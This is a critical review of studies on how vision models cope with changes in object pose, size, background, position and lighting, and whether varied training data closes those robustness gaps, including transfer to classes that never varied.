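Three of the four models improved by three to five points with the larger dataset, but ViT did not. Under linear evaluation, the ImageNet-1k version of ViT was more accurate than the larger-dataset version on all five factors, by 1 to 6.5 points. Its gaps were still larger for four of the five because it was also more accurate at canonical values. So "consistently" holds fairly well for gaps and for averages over models, but not for each model's accuracy on changed images.

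Even where the larger dataset helped, the gain may have come from something other than its size. ImageNet-21k has many more classes as well as more images, and a model trained to distinguish many kinds of furniture may have better features for furniture. The two versions of a model may also have had different training recipes. A cleaner test would be to train one network with one recipe on nested subsets of the same dataset.

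The claim about architecture is better supported. The four ImageNet-21k models, which include a CNN, a transformer and a network with neither convolution nor attention, are within 2.3 points of each other. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), had already found that vision transformers and residual networks such as ResNet-50 were about equally invariant to changes of scale and position, although only the residual networks have convolution built in. In the tests with cut-out objects, transformers had lost less accuracy near the edges of the frame, but that result covers only part of the position range.

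MAE was again the outlier among training objectives, averaging 28% on changed images in the same finetuned runs, while the other ten models ranged from 42% to 49%. Those ten include models with supervised, contrastive, self-distilled and image-text pretraining, and noise could explain many of the small differences between them. It would be more accurate to say that the training objective mattered little among the ten models but a good deal for MAE, at least when few training objects varied.

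### CLIP without any training on the task

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested CLIP by zero-shot classification, which avoids the small training set. They used the original model, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and a version trained on the 2 billion pairs of LAION-2B, a public dataset collected from the web. They list no result for position.

| Factor changed | Original CLIP, accuracy | Share lost | LAION-2B CLIP, accuracy | Share lost |
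|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (canonical values) | 30.1% | – | 31.9% | – |
| Pose | 16.0% | 47% | 15.9% | 50% |
| Size | 18.4% | 39% | 18.2% | 43% |
| Background | 23.6% | 22% | 26.8% | 16% |
| Lighting (spotlight colour) | 28.3% | 6% | 31.9% | 0% |

The original CLIP model has a pose gap of −14.1 points. This is much smaller than the average of −50.0 after finetuning, but it is still a loss of nearly half the model's accuracy. The four factors rank in almost the same order as after finetuning, except that size lowers accuracy more than background does.

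Zero-shot CLIP's 30.1% accuracy at canonical values is more worrying, because a test of how changing a factor affects a model works best if the model can do the task beforehand. A linear classifier on CLIP's image features reached around 80% on such images, so the features distinguish the classes well enough and the problem is mostly in matching them to the class names. Ibrahim's group tried three other phrasings, such as adding "an inanimate object" after the class name, but accuracy stayed between 25% and 31%. The arbitrary choice of canonical values may also have lowered accuracy.

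The LAION-2B model was trained on five times as many image-text pairs but was no better on rotated objects (15.9% against 16.0%) or resized ones, and only somewhat better with new backgrounds. This is only one pair of models, but it is evidence against the idea that more web images alone will make models robust to changes in pose. A larger collection gathered in the same way presumably has about the same small proportion of chairs photographed from below.

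### Why colour and position cost so little

Ibrahim and colleagues point to data augmentation during pretraining to explain why some factors reduce performance much more than others. Randomly cropping a photograph moves the object within the frame, and shifting the photograph's colours resembles a change in the colour of the light. Both operations need only the original pixels, so they can produce a practically unlimited number of training examples with little computation.

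Cropping and recolouring a photograph cannot reproduce changes in three dimensions. A photograph of the front of a chair has no pixels showing its underside, and these operations cannot add them. They also cannot put the chair in front of a lake. Cropping and enlarging a photograph makes the object bigger, but it enlarges the background by the same factor, whereas in this dataset only the object grows.

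The hypothesis fits the order of the gaps, which are smallest for colour and position and much larger for pose, background and size. This is a fairly weak test, since the explanation came after the results. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the gap for pose is more than twice as large as the gap for background or size, when simple augmentation can imitate none of the three.

Other work partly supports the hypothesis. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared 2,200 models on their annotated ImageNet photographs and found that augmentation with random colour changes improved robustness to colour and brightness, as the hypothesis would predict. It also made models less robust to pose, so augmentation may sometimes make three-dimensional changes harder to handle. Bouchacourt and colleagues concluded that the training data were the main source of invariance and that augmentation added to it.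 On that view, models tolerate a coloured spotlight largely because ordinary photographs already include colour casts from sunsets, lamps and badly set cameras.

The zero-shot results support this second view, at least for colour. The original CLIP was trained with random square crops and no colour augmentation, but it lost only 1.8 points when the spotlight changed colour. Either its 400 million image-text pairs were varied enough without colour augmentation, or the change was too mild to matter much. A coloured light leaves an object's outline and parts unchanged, so a model might cope with it under almost any kind of pretraining.

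Deciding between these explanations would require pretraining the same network on the same photographs with and without each augmentation, then measuring all five gaps again. This can't be done with ready-made models.

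## How many varied training examples are needed, 2021 to 2022

Bouchacourt and colleagues concluded in 2021 that variation in the training data is the main source of invariance. The seven-million-image study of 2022 controlled that variation directly to examine how many training examples have to vary and whether it matters which ones do.

### Where a network's invariance comes from

Bouchacourt and colleagues studied a vision transformer and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They altered ImageNet photographs, for example by shifting, zooming or darkening them, and measured how invariant the models' features were. Their method was similar to the one Speicher and colleagues later used, but with the scale reversed, so that 1 means full invariance and 0 means none.

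One study compared a transformer and ResNet-18 before and after training, and with and without augmentation by random crops and horizontal flips. Training made both architectures more invariant to shifts and to changes in colour and brightness, while augmentation added only a little shift invariance. The transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than ResNet-18, even before training.

Training left the average invariance to zooming in unchanged and reduced invariance to rotation within the image plane. The loss of rotation invariance fits the thesis rather well. People seldom tilt the camera, so a network trained on ImageNet sees few tilted objects and gets little training in ignoring tilt.

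Bouchacourt and colleagues also checked whether the learned invariances match the ways ImageNet photographs differ. They took two photographs of the same class, altered one, and measured whether its features moved closer to those of the other. No single alteration brought pairs closer in every class, but the best one for each class did, raising similarity by 3.4% on average. The best alteration for velvet, wool and similar textiles was rotation, which makes sense because cloth has no right way up. Training also tended to increase invariance to the alterations that ranked near the top for a class. This agreement is partly circular, though, because the features came from a network trained on the same photographs.

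The larger weakness is that the variation in ImageNet stayed the same throughout. The comparison shows that learning matters more for these invariances than architecture or augmentation does. It can't show that variation in the data is responsible, because a trained network differs from an untrained one in many other ways, including the labels it has learned. The alterations also left out three-dimensional changes in pose.

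Augmentation may also have benefits that the invariance scores don't measure. ResNet-18 reached 63.5% accuracy on ImageNet without augmentation. Random shifts alone raised this to 69.1% and random crops raised it to 70.1%, while measured invariance barely changed. However, random cropping lowered accuracy in about 12% of the classes.

Wang and colleagues did change the data in *A3D* (2022). They rendered 21 training datasets with reduced variety in four factors (objects, environments, materials and camera angles), pretrained models on them, and tested the models on five tasks. Reducing the variety of environments hurt performance most, and that loss was harder to repair with finetuning than the others. This is better evidence that variation in the data matters. But the tests measured performance on whole tasks, so we can infer little from them about how many examples must vary before a gap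 closes.

### Varying every object, or only some of them

Ibrahim and colleagues ran two experiments on how many varied training examples are needed. Both raise the varied share of the training data from 5% to 95%, but the percentages refer to different things in each experiment.

As an invented example, suppose a training set has 40 chairs and the model sees each one 100 times. In the first experiment, a varied share of 5% means every chair appears rotated in 5 of its 100 showings. In the second, it means 2 of the 40 chairs appear rotated and the other 38 are always upright. Both plans could give the model 200 rotated showings, spread over all 40 chairs in the first experiment and only two in the second.

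When every instance varied, robustness to all five factors improved. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that at least half of the images must vary to close the gaps, though at 50% the gaps for pose and size were still quite large. In ordinary photo collections, far fewer than half of the images vary in pose.

Varying only some instances is closer to what a developer could do in practice, since they might have a few objects scanned from all sides and ordinary pictures of the rest. But it gave much worse results, at least when few instances varied.

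### One model from 0% to 95%

The table shows results from the second experiment for the vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, after finetuning. The varied share is the percentage of training instances that were varied. All accuracies are for held-out instances, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Varied share of instances | Pose: canonical | Pose: changed | Pose: gap | Position: canonical | Position: changed | Position: gap |
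|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 37.5% | −47.0 | 84.4% | 81.7% | −2.8 |
| 5% | 88.9% | 39.8% | −49.1 | 87.0% | 45.8% | −41.2 |
| 25% | 79.6% | 61.4% | −18.2 | 88.9% | 71.8% | −17.1 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 68.4% | −14.9 | 81.5% | 75.5% | −6.0 |
| 75% | 74.1% | 71.5% | −2.6 | 81.5% | 80.0% | −1.5 |
| 95% | 70.7% | 73.8% | +3.0 | 87.0% | 81.9% | −5.2 |

Varying pose in the training data nearly doubled accuracy on rotated objects, and most of the gain came by the time a quarter of the instances varied.

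With position, by contrast, the model handled off-centre objects well when it had seen none of them in finetuning. When 5% of the training objects varied in position, accuracy on off-centre objects fell by 36 points, and it returned to its original level only when the share reached 95%. A developer who looked only at the runs from 5% upwards would conclude that variation had taught the model to cope with position, but the improvement was mostly a recovery from that initial drop.

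The pose gap also closed for two reasons, only one of them welcome. The change in a gap is the change in accuracy on changed images minus the change in canonical accuracy. Between 5% and 95%, accuracy on rotated objects rose by 34.0 points and accuracy on upright objects fell by 18.2, so

change in gap = 34.0 − (−18.2) = 52.2 points

About a third of the apparent improvement came from the model getting worse at upright objects. Its 18-point fall represents only ten of the 54 canonical test images, so the exact size is uncertain. But across all eleven models, average canonical accuracy in the pose runs fell from 86% to 73%, and only one model's accuracy did not fall. The likely cause is that 95% of the instances varied, leaving very few objects that the model saw only in the canonical pose.

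### The same pattern in all eleven models

Averaging the published finetuning results over the eleven models gives the following accuracies on held-out objects with one factor changed. (The figure for lighting at 50% leaves out one model, whose result is missing.)

| Factor | No variation | 5% of instances | 25% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 33% | 35% | 58% | 64% | 69% |
| Background | 61% | 49% | 67% | 74% | 80% |
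| Size | 63% | 44% | 64% | 70% | 76% |
| Position | 76% | 45% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| Lighting (spotlight colour) | 79% | 48% | 69% | 74% | 80% |

Without variation, accuracies for background, position and lighting were almost 20 points apart. Once some instances varied, they stayed within about four points of each other, whatever the share of varying instances. Which of these three factors varied seems to make little difference, while the number of varying instances mattered far more. Size was somewhat harder and pose clearly harder, but their accuracy curves had much the same shape.

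The number of varied examples a model needs depends on how robust it was beforehand. For pose, accuracy rose slightly even when only 5% of the instances varied. To get back to their starting accuracy, models needed variation in somewhere between 5% and 25% of the instances for background, about a quarter for size, more than half for position, and more than three quarters for lighting. A developer who finetunes one of these models might therefore do best to add no variation in position or lighting unless most of the objects can vary.

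Each class had 50 objects, some kept for testing, so a 5% share is at most two or three varying objects per class, and a 25% share is about a dozen. Alcorn and colleagues' AlexNet experiment used one 3D model per class, so it left open whether more 3D models would have helped with new objects. These results suggest that they would have, at least in part, since a few dozen varying objects per class roughly doubled accuracy on rotated held-out objects.

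### Why a few varied objects can be worse than none

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the drop at 5% to overfitting, where a model learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. If one of the only two chairs it saw off-centre had a red cushion, for example, the model might learn to recognise off-centre chairs by that cushion. It would still recognise centred chairs because it had seen dozens of them.

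In linear evaluation, the ten models other than MAE fell from about 71% accuracy on off-centre objects without variation to 44% when 5% of the instances varied. Because the encoder was frozen, its features were just as good as before, so the linear classifier must have learned a worse rule for using them.

How badly such a classifier overfits may depend on how often it sees the varying objects. Each object has 101 images for position but only one at the canonical values. If a share p of the instances varies and each of those contributes k images, while every other instance contributes one, then

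share of training images from varying objects = pk ÷ (pk + 1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and k = 101, the varying objects would supply 84% of the training images. Most of the images would therefore come from two or three objects per class, and the other objects would contribute little. If each varying object contributed just one image, the share would be 5%.

Ibrahim and colleagues don't state how many images each varying object contributed, and their results don't settle the question. Background has only 25 values, so when 5% of objects varied, those objects would have made up 57% of the images instead of 84%. If the number of images were decisive, the models should have coped much better with changed backgrounds than with changed lighting or position, but they reached 49% for background, 48% for lighting and 45% for position. However, if every object had carried equal weight, it is hard to see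 how 5% of the images could have caused a 31-point drop. Most likely a few objects did take up a large part of the training, and the harm came from there being so few of them. The first experiment fits this reading, since variation spread over every object helped from the start.

Tuning could have made the drop worse. If Ibrahim and colleagues again chose the learning rate by canonical accuracy, they may have picked settings that worked well for the many canonical objects but poorly for the changed images.

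A mismatch between the two test sets is a less likely explanation. The canonical scores seem to come from 54 objects. If each had appeared on all 25 backgrounds, the accuracies for changed backgrounds would be multiples of 1/1,350, but most are not. The changed images may therefore show other or additional held-out objects, or the averaging may differ. Either could shift a gap by several points, but neither can explain a fall of 31 points for position, because accuracy on changed images, presumably the same ones, returned to 80% when most instances varied.

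A cleaner experiment would show every training object equally often, fix the total number of varied images, and change only the number of objects those images are spread over. Publishing accuracy on changed images of the training objects would also help. If that accuracy were near 100% at a share of 5% while accuracy on held-out objects stayed at 45%, the model would clearly be overfitting.

### Finetuning makes better use of variation

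Ibrahim and colleagues compared finetuning with linear evaluation by fitting a straight line to the gap as the share of varied instances grows. A slope of 0.4 means that the gap shrinks by 0.4 points for each additional percent of instances that vary. The preprint's text gives an average slope of 0.359 for finetuning and 0.441 for linear evaluation but concludes that finetuning benefits more, although by those slopes linear evaluation does.

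The two labels are almost certainly swapped. The preprint's appendix lists a slope for each factor, and these average 0.359 for linear evaluation and 0.441 for finetuning. The published accuracies match the appendix, since a line fitted to the finetuning results for pose has a slope of 0.454, the same value the appendix lists. The conclusion still holds once the two numbers are switched.

The advantage of finetuning is clearer in accuracies than in slopes. When no training instances varied, the ten models other than MAE averaged 77% on canonical images with linear evaluation and 84% with finetuning, a few points lower than when 5% of instances varied. On rotated objects, they averaged 33% with linear evaluation and 34% with finetuning. When 95% of instances varied in pose, those averages rose to 60% and 70%. Finetuning probably gains more because it can change the encoder so that an upright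 chair and a tipped-over one produce more similar features.

MAE had the most extreme gap between finetuning and linear evaluation. On rotated objects it reached 54% after finetuning with 95% of the instances varying, but only 8% under linear evaluation.

Pretraining on more data also helped models benefit from the variation. After finetuning with 95% of the instances varying, the four models pretrained on ImageNet-1k scored between 59% and 73% on rotated objects. Their ImageNet-21k versions all scored between 73.1% and 73.8%, an even narrower range than when 5% of the instances varied. MLP-Mixer gained 14 points from the larger dataset, while ViT gained less than half a point.

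### Does variation in one factor help with the others?

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether varying one factor makes a model more robust to the others. They report that it does, by as much as 41% in linear evaluation and 48% after finetuning. These figures are slopes, and they greatly overstate the gain.

The fitted lines start at a share of 5%, where accuracy had collapsed, and leave out the runs without variation. They measure how fast a model recovers, not how much better it is than one that saw no varied objects. For example, when pose varied, the slope for the position gap after finetuning was 0.442, or about 40 points over the range from 5% to 95%. Since the position gap can't have ended far above zero, it must have been 30 points or more at a share of 5%, compared with about 6 without variation. Apparently a few rotated objects harmed a model's handling of off-centre objects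 nearly as much as a few off-centre objects did.

Falling canonical accuracy inflates the slopes further. All the gaps in a run share the same canonical accuracy, so in the pose runs its fall added about 0.13 to the slope of every factor. This would have narrowed the position gap by about 12 points even if the model had learned nothing about position.

Some of the slopes make no sense as measures of learned robustness. When only the spotlight's colour varied, finetuned models closed the position gap faster (0.481) than the lighting gap (0.444), but training on coloured light can hardly teach a model more about position than about coloured light. More plausibly, a model trained with few varied objects performs badly on any departure from the canonical picture and recovers as the number of varied objects grows, more or less regardless of the factor.

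A second figure from the same study is more believable. When half of the instances varied in one factor, the gaps for the other factors changed by an average of 1 to 3 points. Even an effect that small would be useful if real, but it amounts to only one or two of the 54 canonical test images.

Pose again differed from the other factors. Its gap closed at a slope of 0.454 when the finetuning examples varied in pose, but at only 0.24 to 0.28 when they varied in another factor.

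### Varying all five factors together

In a last set of runs, Ibrahim and colleagues varied all five factors at once during training and compared the gaps with those of models trained without variation. The gaps shrank substantially for most factors, and pose improved the most. The lighting gap did not shrink, perhaps because it was already small.

They conclude from this that accuracy on rotated objects improves noticeably only when several factors vary together in training. That doesn't follow, because pose was itself one of the five factors varied. The fair comparison is with models trained with only pose varied, whose average accuracy on rotated objects rose from 33% to 69%. Pose also had the largest initial gap, and so the most room to improve. Testing whether the other four factors add anything would require training one group of models on varied pose and another on varied pose plus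 the other four, with the same number of images and objects, and comparing their accuracy on rotated held-out objects.

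## Whether robustness reaches classes that never varied, 2020 to 2022

In the experiments so far that varied the training images, every class had at least a few varied objects. Developers often can't get varied images for every class. A furniture shop, for example, might have full 3D scans of its chairs but only catalogue photographs of its lamps. The shop would benefit if a model that had learned to recognise chairs lying on their sides could also recognise lamps in that position.

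Four studies from 2020 to 2022 bear on whether neural networks can do this, and at first sight they contradict each other.

### Unseen combinations of class and viewpoint

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020; journal version 2022), Madan, Henry and colleagues asked whether a network that has seen one car model only from the front and another only from the side can recognise the first car from the side. They arranged their images in a square grid, with a row for each class and a column for each viewpoint. For one dataset, which contains photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, they used six classes, such as bus and tank, and six viewpoints, which makes 36 cells.

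They kept six cells for testing, one in each row and column, and trained networks on a growing number of the other cells. The total number of training images stayed the same, so adding cells meant fewer images in each. They used no pretraining, so the networks could not have learned the missing views from ordinary photographs.

As training covered more cells, the networks did substantially better on cells they had never seen. They did somewhat worse on new images from the cells they had seen, because each class now looked more varied and was harder to learn. The same happened with rendered street scenes of five car models, and with handwritten digits shown at nine positions or nine sizes.

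The networks had to predict both the class and the viewpoint, and the main score is √(class accuracy × viewpoint accuracy). Class accuracy alone did not rise at every step, which Madan and colleagues attribute to the random choice of cells.

Accuracy on the unseen cells still rose when Madan and colleagues started with the nearest views and then added increasingly distant ones, so the benefit did not come only from views close to the missing one. Networks trained on cars seen from front to side also got better at recognising them from side to back as the training views became more varied.

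They also compared two ways of learning to recognize class and viewpoint. The shared design used the same layers for both tasks up to the last step, while the separate design used one network for each. The shared design was equal or slightly better on familiar combinations of class and viewpoint, but the separate design was much better on unseen ones. Separate networks still did better with an eighth as many neurons, so size doesn't explain the difference.

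Madan and colleagues explain this by looking at individual neurons in the last convolutional layer. After scaling each neuron's average activity in the grid to run from 0 to 1, they compute

selectivity = (a − b) ÷ (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest activity across viewpoints)

Here a is the neuron's average activity for its preferred class and b is its average for all other classes. The invariance score uses only the preferred class. Suppose a neuron's activity averages 0.9 for its preferred car model, ranging from 0.8 to 1.0 as the car turns, and 0.1 for the other models. Its selectivity and invariance are both 0.8, so its specialisation score, the square root of their product, is also 0.8. Viewpoint neurons get a similar score with the roles of class and viewpoint swapped.

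Specialisation rose with the number of cells in training and was higher in the separate networks. This correlation can't show that specialised neurons caused the better accuracy, but a network that never has to output the viewpoint can plausibly discard it more easily.

Architecture mattered too, at least for position. Without the pooling step at the end of the network, class accuracy on unseen combinations of digit and position fell to the baseline.

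These results are encouraging, but they differ slightly from the shop's case because every class appeared from the same number of directions. No class stayed in one canonical pose while the rest varied. In the street scenes, each class was also a single car model, so the test images showed a shape already seen in training from a new direction.

### Objects from entirely new classes

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, tested models on classes that were absent from training. They started from the observation that people can often recognise an unfamiliar object in a new position or from a new angle after seeing it once, an ability they call online invariance.

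Researchers trained seven CNNs, including ResNet-50, on 2,500 3D objects from ten classes such as bench, bottle and bus. The objects had no surface texture and appeared on a black background. Each network learned from objects that varied in just one way: position, size, rotation within the image plane, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. For comparison, the researchers trained other networks on the same objects without variation.

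The test used ten new classes, including chairs, lamps and guitars. A network can't classify objects into classes it wasn't trained on, so the researchers compared features instead. Each trial used a target image of one object and five candidate images, one of which showed the same object after another random change. The trial counted as correct if that candidate's features were the most similar to the target's. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

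The networks chose correctly in about 90% of trials for every change except viewpoint, where accuracy was about 70%. With greyscale photographs of real objects, accuracy for viewpoint fell to about 60%. Networks trained without variation did consistently worse, so the invariance came from the training rather than the architecture.

More surprisingly, the number of training objects made no visible difference, and five per class (50 in all) worked about as well as 500 per class. In the seven-million-image study, varying only two or three objects per class did more harm than good for most factors, but the other objects in those classes stayed canonical. In this experiment every object varied, and the networks never had to classify an object they hadn't seen in training.

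Biscione and Bowers also trained a network without class labels to tell whether two images showed the same object. On pairs from the new classes, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 83% for viewpoint and 95% or more for the other changes. Without variation in training, it stayed close to 50% for every type of change.

As a further check, they compared the similarity of features between two views of one object with the similarity between different objects, much as Speicher and colleagues later did. By this measure too, the networks had learned strong invariance that carried over to new classes.

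Robustness did not carry over from one kind of change to another, except between brightness and contrast. For example, training on shifted objects didn't help with rotated ones. This is another reason to doubt the large benefits across factors that Ibrahim and colleagues inferred from their fitted slopes.

The viewpoint result needs some care because the camera went all the way round each object but was never directly above or underneath it, so the objects never appeared upside down. The task was also easier than classification in one respect, since a network only had to match an object to itself and didn't need to recognise that two different lamps are both lamps.

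### Classes with only a few examples

Ordinary photo collections rarely contain the same number of images for each class. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, by Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), studies long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have many images and most have very few. If a network learns from the large classes that rotating an image doesn't change its class, it should apply this to the small classes too.

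They built their main test from Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters. They removed images until 7,864 remained for training, with 4,828 (61%) in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They made one version with randomly rotated characters, another with backgrounds of varying brightness, and a third with thickened or thinned strokes. Each training image received one random change, which then stayed fixed. They repeated this with 30 random choices of which classes were large and which were small, so that no character was always common or always rare.

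To measure invariance they used the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, or eKLD, which compares the probabilities a classifier assigns before and after a change:

eKLD = average of Σⱼ P(j | x) ln [P(j | x) ÷ P(j | x′)]

Here x is an image, x′ is a randomly changed copy of it, and P(j | x) is the probability the classifier gives to class j for x. The average is over many images and changes. If the changes never affect the probabilities, the result is 0, and larger values mean less invariance.

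In an invented example, a two-class classifier assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a character, then 0.6 and 0.4 after the character is rotated. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The predicted label is the same, so accuracy does not change. But the divergence has no upper limit, so a few images on which the classifier switches from one confident prediction to another can dominate the average.

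Zhou and colleagues computed the measure separately for each class on held-out test images. For all three kinds of change, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. They then switched to class-balanced sampling late in training, which showed the network small and large classes equally often. This made the networks more invariant overall, but invariance still depended on class size, since showing a small class's five rotated characters more often adds no new rotations.

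Small classes contain both fewer original characters and fewer examples of the change. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues made another dataset in which every class had five original characters and the larger classes had more changed copies of them. Invariance was still lower in smaller classes. So the number of rotations that a network is trained on in a class matters in itself, even when rotation works the same way in every class.

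The small classes in this experiment did vary, but each had only a handful of examples. So variation in large classes doesn't fully make up for having so few examples in small ones. The experiment doesn't show that the large classes gave no help, because that would require a comparison with networks trained on large classes that never varied.

### Generating the missing variation

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a method they call Generative Invariance Transfer. They first train an image generator on the whole dataset, without class labels, to produce different versions of an image, for instance with another background. Because the generator starts from an existing image, it doesn't have to learn what each character looks like, and it can apply changes it learned mostly from large classes to images from small ones.

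They then train the classifier as usual, with balanced sampling, but replace some of the images from small classes with generated versions. They leave large classes unchanged because these already have enough real variation and the generated images are lower quality.

The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The models in both columns were trained with balanced sampling and LDAM, an objective designed for uneven class sizes. All datasets are long-tailed versions of the originals.

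| Dataset | Without generated images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Kuzushiji-49, background brightness | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| Kuzushiji-49, stroke thickness | 50.4% | 56.8% |
| German traffic signs | 77.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 20.5% | 22.0% |

The largest gains came on the Kuzushiji characters and the traffic signs, where lighting, weather and backgrounds vary a lot. On the characters, the generated images also made invariance more even across classes, and the smallest classes improved most. When Zhou and colleagues applied the true change in stroke thickness instead of the generated one, accuracy reached 60.4%, so the generator provided most of the possible benefit. For background brightness, the generator did better than the true change (58.9% against 54.5%), perhaps because it had also learned some natural variation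 in the handwriting.

The method did not improve results on iNaturalist, a collection of 8,142 species. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a stronger generator may be needed to keep similar species distinct. On CIFAR-100, RandAugment, a set of ready-made image alterations, gave the best result in their comparison, reaching 45.5% with an ordinary training objective. They also left rotation out of the generator experiments because they knew of no work in which this kind of generator had learned it. Turning an object in three dimensions is presumably even harder, since the generator would have to produce the side that the image doesn't show.

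Even where the method works, the generator transfers invariance between classes by giving each small class varied images of its own. The classifier itself gets no better at transferring it. This fits the diagnosis that a classifier needs varied training images within a class, whether real or generated.

### Varying half of the classes

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the furniture shop's problem. They picked 27 of their 54 classes at random and varied one factor in half of the instances of each. The other 27 classes appeared only at canonical values. They compared the two groups of classes on held-out objects. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied whether robustness carries over between classes. However, the earlier work on new objects and long-tailed data had addressed much the same question.

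After finetuning, the average gap was −50.0 points. They call this more than double the gap without any variation in training, which was −20.4. But the two figures don't measure the same thing. The earlier gap compares changed images with canonical ones, across all classes. The caption of the new table describes a difference between the classes that varied in training and the classes that did not, and the caption of the matching table for linear evaluation calls it a difference in validation accuracy. The likeliest meaning is therefore

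accuracy on changed images of never-varied classes − accuracy on changed images of varied classes

The −50 alone doesn't show that varying some classes harmed the rest, because a figure like this can grow when the varied classes improve, without the others getting worse.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if the varied classes are 45.9 points ahead on off-centre objects, the never-varied classes can reach at most 54.1%. When no class varied in training, the average over all classes was 76%. The table applies the same reasoning to each factor.

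| Factor | Gap between the two groups of classes, in points | Highest possible accuracy for never-varied classes | Average accuracy on changed images when nothing varied in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −45.9 | 54% | 76% |
| Lighting (spotlight colour) | −49.7 | 50% | 79% |
| Size | −47.9 | 52% | 63% |
| Background | −46.2 | 54% | 61% |
| Pose | −60.3 | 40% | 33% |

If this reading of the table is right, varying half of the classes clearly reduced accuracy on the other half when position or lighting changed. The two random halves could differ in difficulty by several points, but hardly by enough to explain a fall of more than 20. The evidence of a fall is weaker for size and background, where the bound is closer to the old accuracy, and the bound for pose doesn't show that accuracy fell.

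The real accuracies were probably well below these limits. When half of the instances in every class varied, models recognised 74% of off-centre objects and 64% of rotated ones. If the varied classes did about as well here, the never-varied classes would have scored about 28% for off-centre objects and 4% for rotated ones, which is hardly better than guessing. These are rough estimates, since the varied classes could have done better or worse.

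A fairer comparison uses the same number of varied objects. Varying half of the instances in half of the classes changes about a quarter of all objects. When Ibrahim and colleagues spread that quarter over every class, average accuracy on off-centre objects was 68%. A developer who can vary only a quarter of the objects would therefore do much better to pick some from each class.

The average gap varied little between models, from −45.1 points for SimCLR to −54.2 for iBOT pretrained on ImageNet-21k. For the four models tested in both versions, the gap averaged −50.6 points with ImageNet-1k pretraining and −50.7 with ImageNet-21k. More pretraining data had helped somewhat when nothing varied, but it didn't narrow the gap between the two groups of classes. It may still have raised accuracy in both.

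### Whether similar classes benefit

A model might transfer what it learned about chairs to stools but not to lamps. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues measured how similar each never-varied class was to the nearest class that had varied, and plotted the gap against this similarity.

Similarity made little difference to the gap for the large majority of classes. Only very similar classes had noticeably smaller gaps, and the most dissimilar classes had larger ones.

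The weakness is that they measured similarity with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns to represent words, based on how people use them in text. "Piano" and "guitar" have similar embeddings because people write about them in similar contexts, but the instruments don't look much alike. A microwave and a mailbox may look more alike, but people rarely mention them together.

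The flat middle of the plot could mean that visual similarity hardly matters, or that word embeddings capture it poorly, which tends to flatten any real relationship. The differences at the two ends are harder to dismiss, but they probably depend on few classes. A better measure would compare the features of canonical images, which these encoders already provide.

### Why the results differ

Biscione and Bowers suggest one way to reconcile the results. They warn that a network with invariant features may lose them when retrained on new classes, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, so they avoided retraining in their own test. In earlier work on position, they had found that networks were more likely to keep the invariance if the new training data were simpler than the old. On this view, the encoders in the half-of-classes experiment could have started out fairly robust and then become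 less so as they learned 27 classes from canonical images alone.

Linear evaluation can test whether forgetting inside the encoder causes the gap, because the encoder stays frozen. Ibrahim and colleagues list results for ten models under both linear evaluation and finetuning. Excluding MAE, which could barely do the task with a frozen encoder, the position gap between the two groups of classes averaged −45.8 points under linear evaluation and −46.9 after finetuning. The gap was almost as large with a frozen encoder, so such forgetting can't be the main cause.

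The classifier on top must therefore have learned a bad rule. One explanation, inferred from the experiment's design, is that it treated an off-centre position as evidence for the 27 varied classes. Every off-centre object in the training images belonged to one of those classes, so this rule could have reduced the training error. Because lamps had always been centred in training, the classifier would then be more likely to label an off-centre lamp "chair".

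Probability theory shows how strong such a cue can be. Take a varied class A and a never-varied class B that are equally common, and assume that within each class an object's position is unrelated to its shape. Then

odds of A against B = [P(shape | A) ÷ P(shape | B)] × [P(off-centre | A) ÷ P(off-centre | B)]

If 25% of the images of A are off-centre but only 0.5% of the images of B are, off-centre objects are 50 times as common in A as in B. The shape then has to favour B by more than 50 to 1 before B becomes the better answer. In the experiment, objects from the never-varied classes were never off-centre in training, so this ratio is infinite. A real classifier has finite weights and won't rule out B completely, but its training pushes it towards choosing A for off-centre objects.

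For this to happen, the features must still contain some information about position. That is compatible with the good results on new objects, because in the five-way choice an object's features could shift noticeably and still resemble the original more than the other four candidates did. A linear classifier can detect and use the remaining shift.

Comparing shared and separate networks supports this account. A shared network had to keep viewpoint information in its features, where the part that predicted the class could also use it, and it did much worse than separate networks on unseen combinations.

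Two other results fit this explanation less well. In the grid experiment, the missing combination of class and viewpoint also had zero probability in training, yet the networks handled it better as the other cells filled up. With six classes, a viewpoint that appears with only two of them in training is a strong clue to the class, while one that appears with five only rules out the sixth. Perhaps the weaker clue helps so little that networks mostly don't use it. The similarity analysis also fits poorly, because a similar varied class should be the most likely wrong answer, yet very similar classes were harmed least.

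The cue also does not explain the long-tailed results, because every class there received random changes of the same kind. The more likely problem is that the classifier had only five images of a rare character from which to learn which features to ignore. Zhou and colleagues did not settle the deeper reason, and a mathematical account of poor transfer between classes came only in 2024 and 2025.

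Uneven numbers of training images could also have contributed to the gaps in the half-of-classes experiment, just as they may have worsened the drop when only 5% of instances varied. If the training set included every position image of each varied object, about 98% of the training images would have come from the varied classes. The classifier would then favour those classes for any image that was hard to classify, including centred ones.

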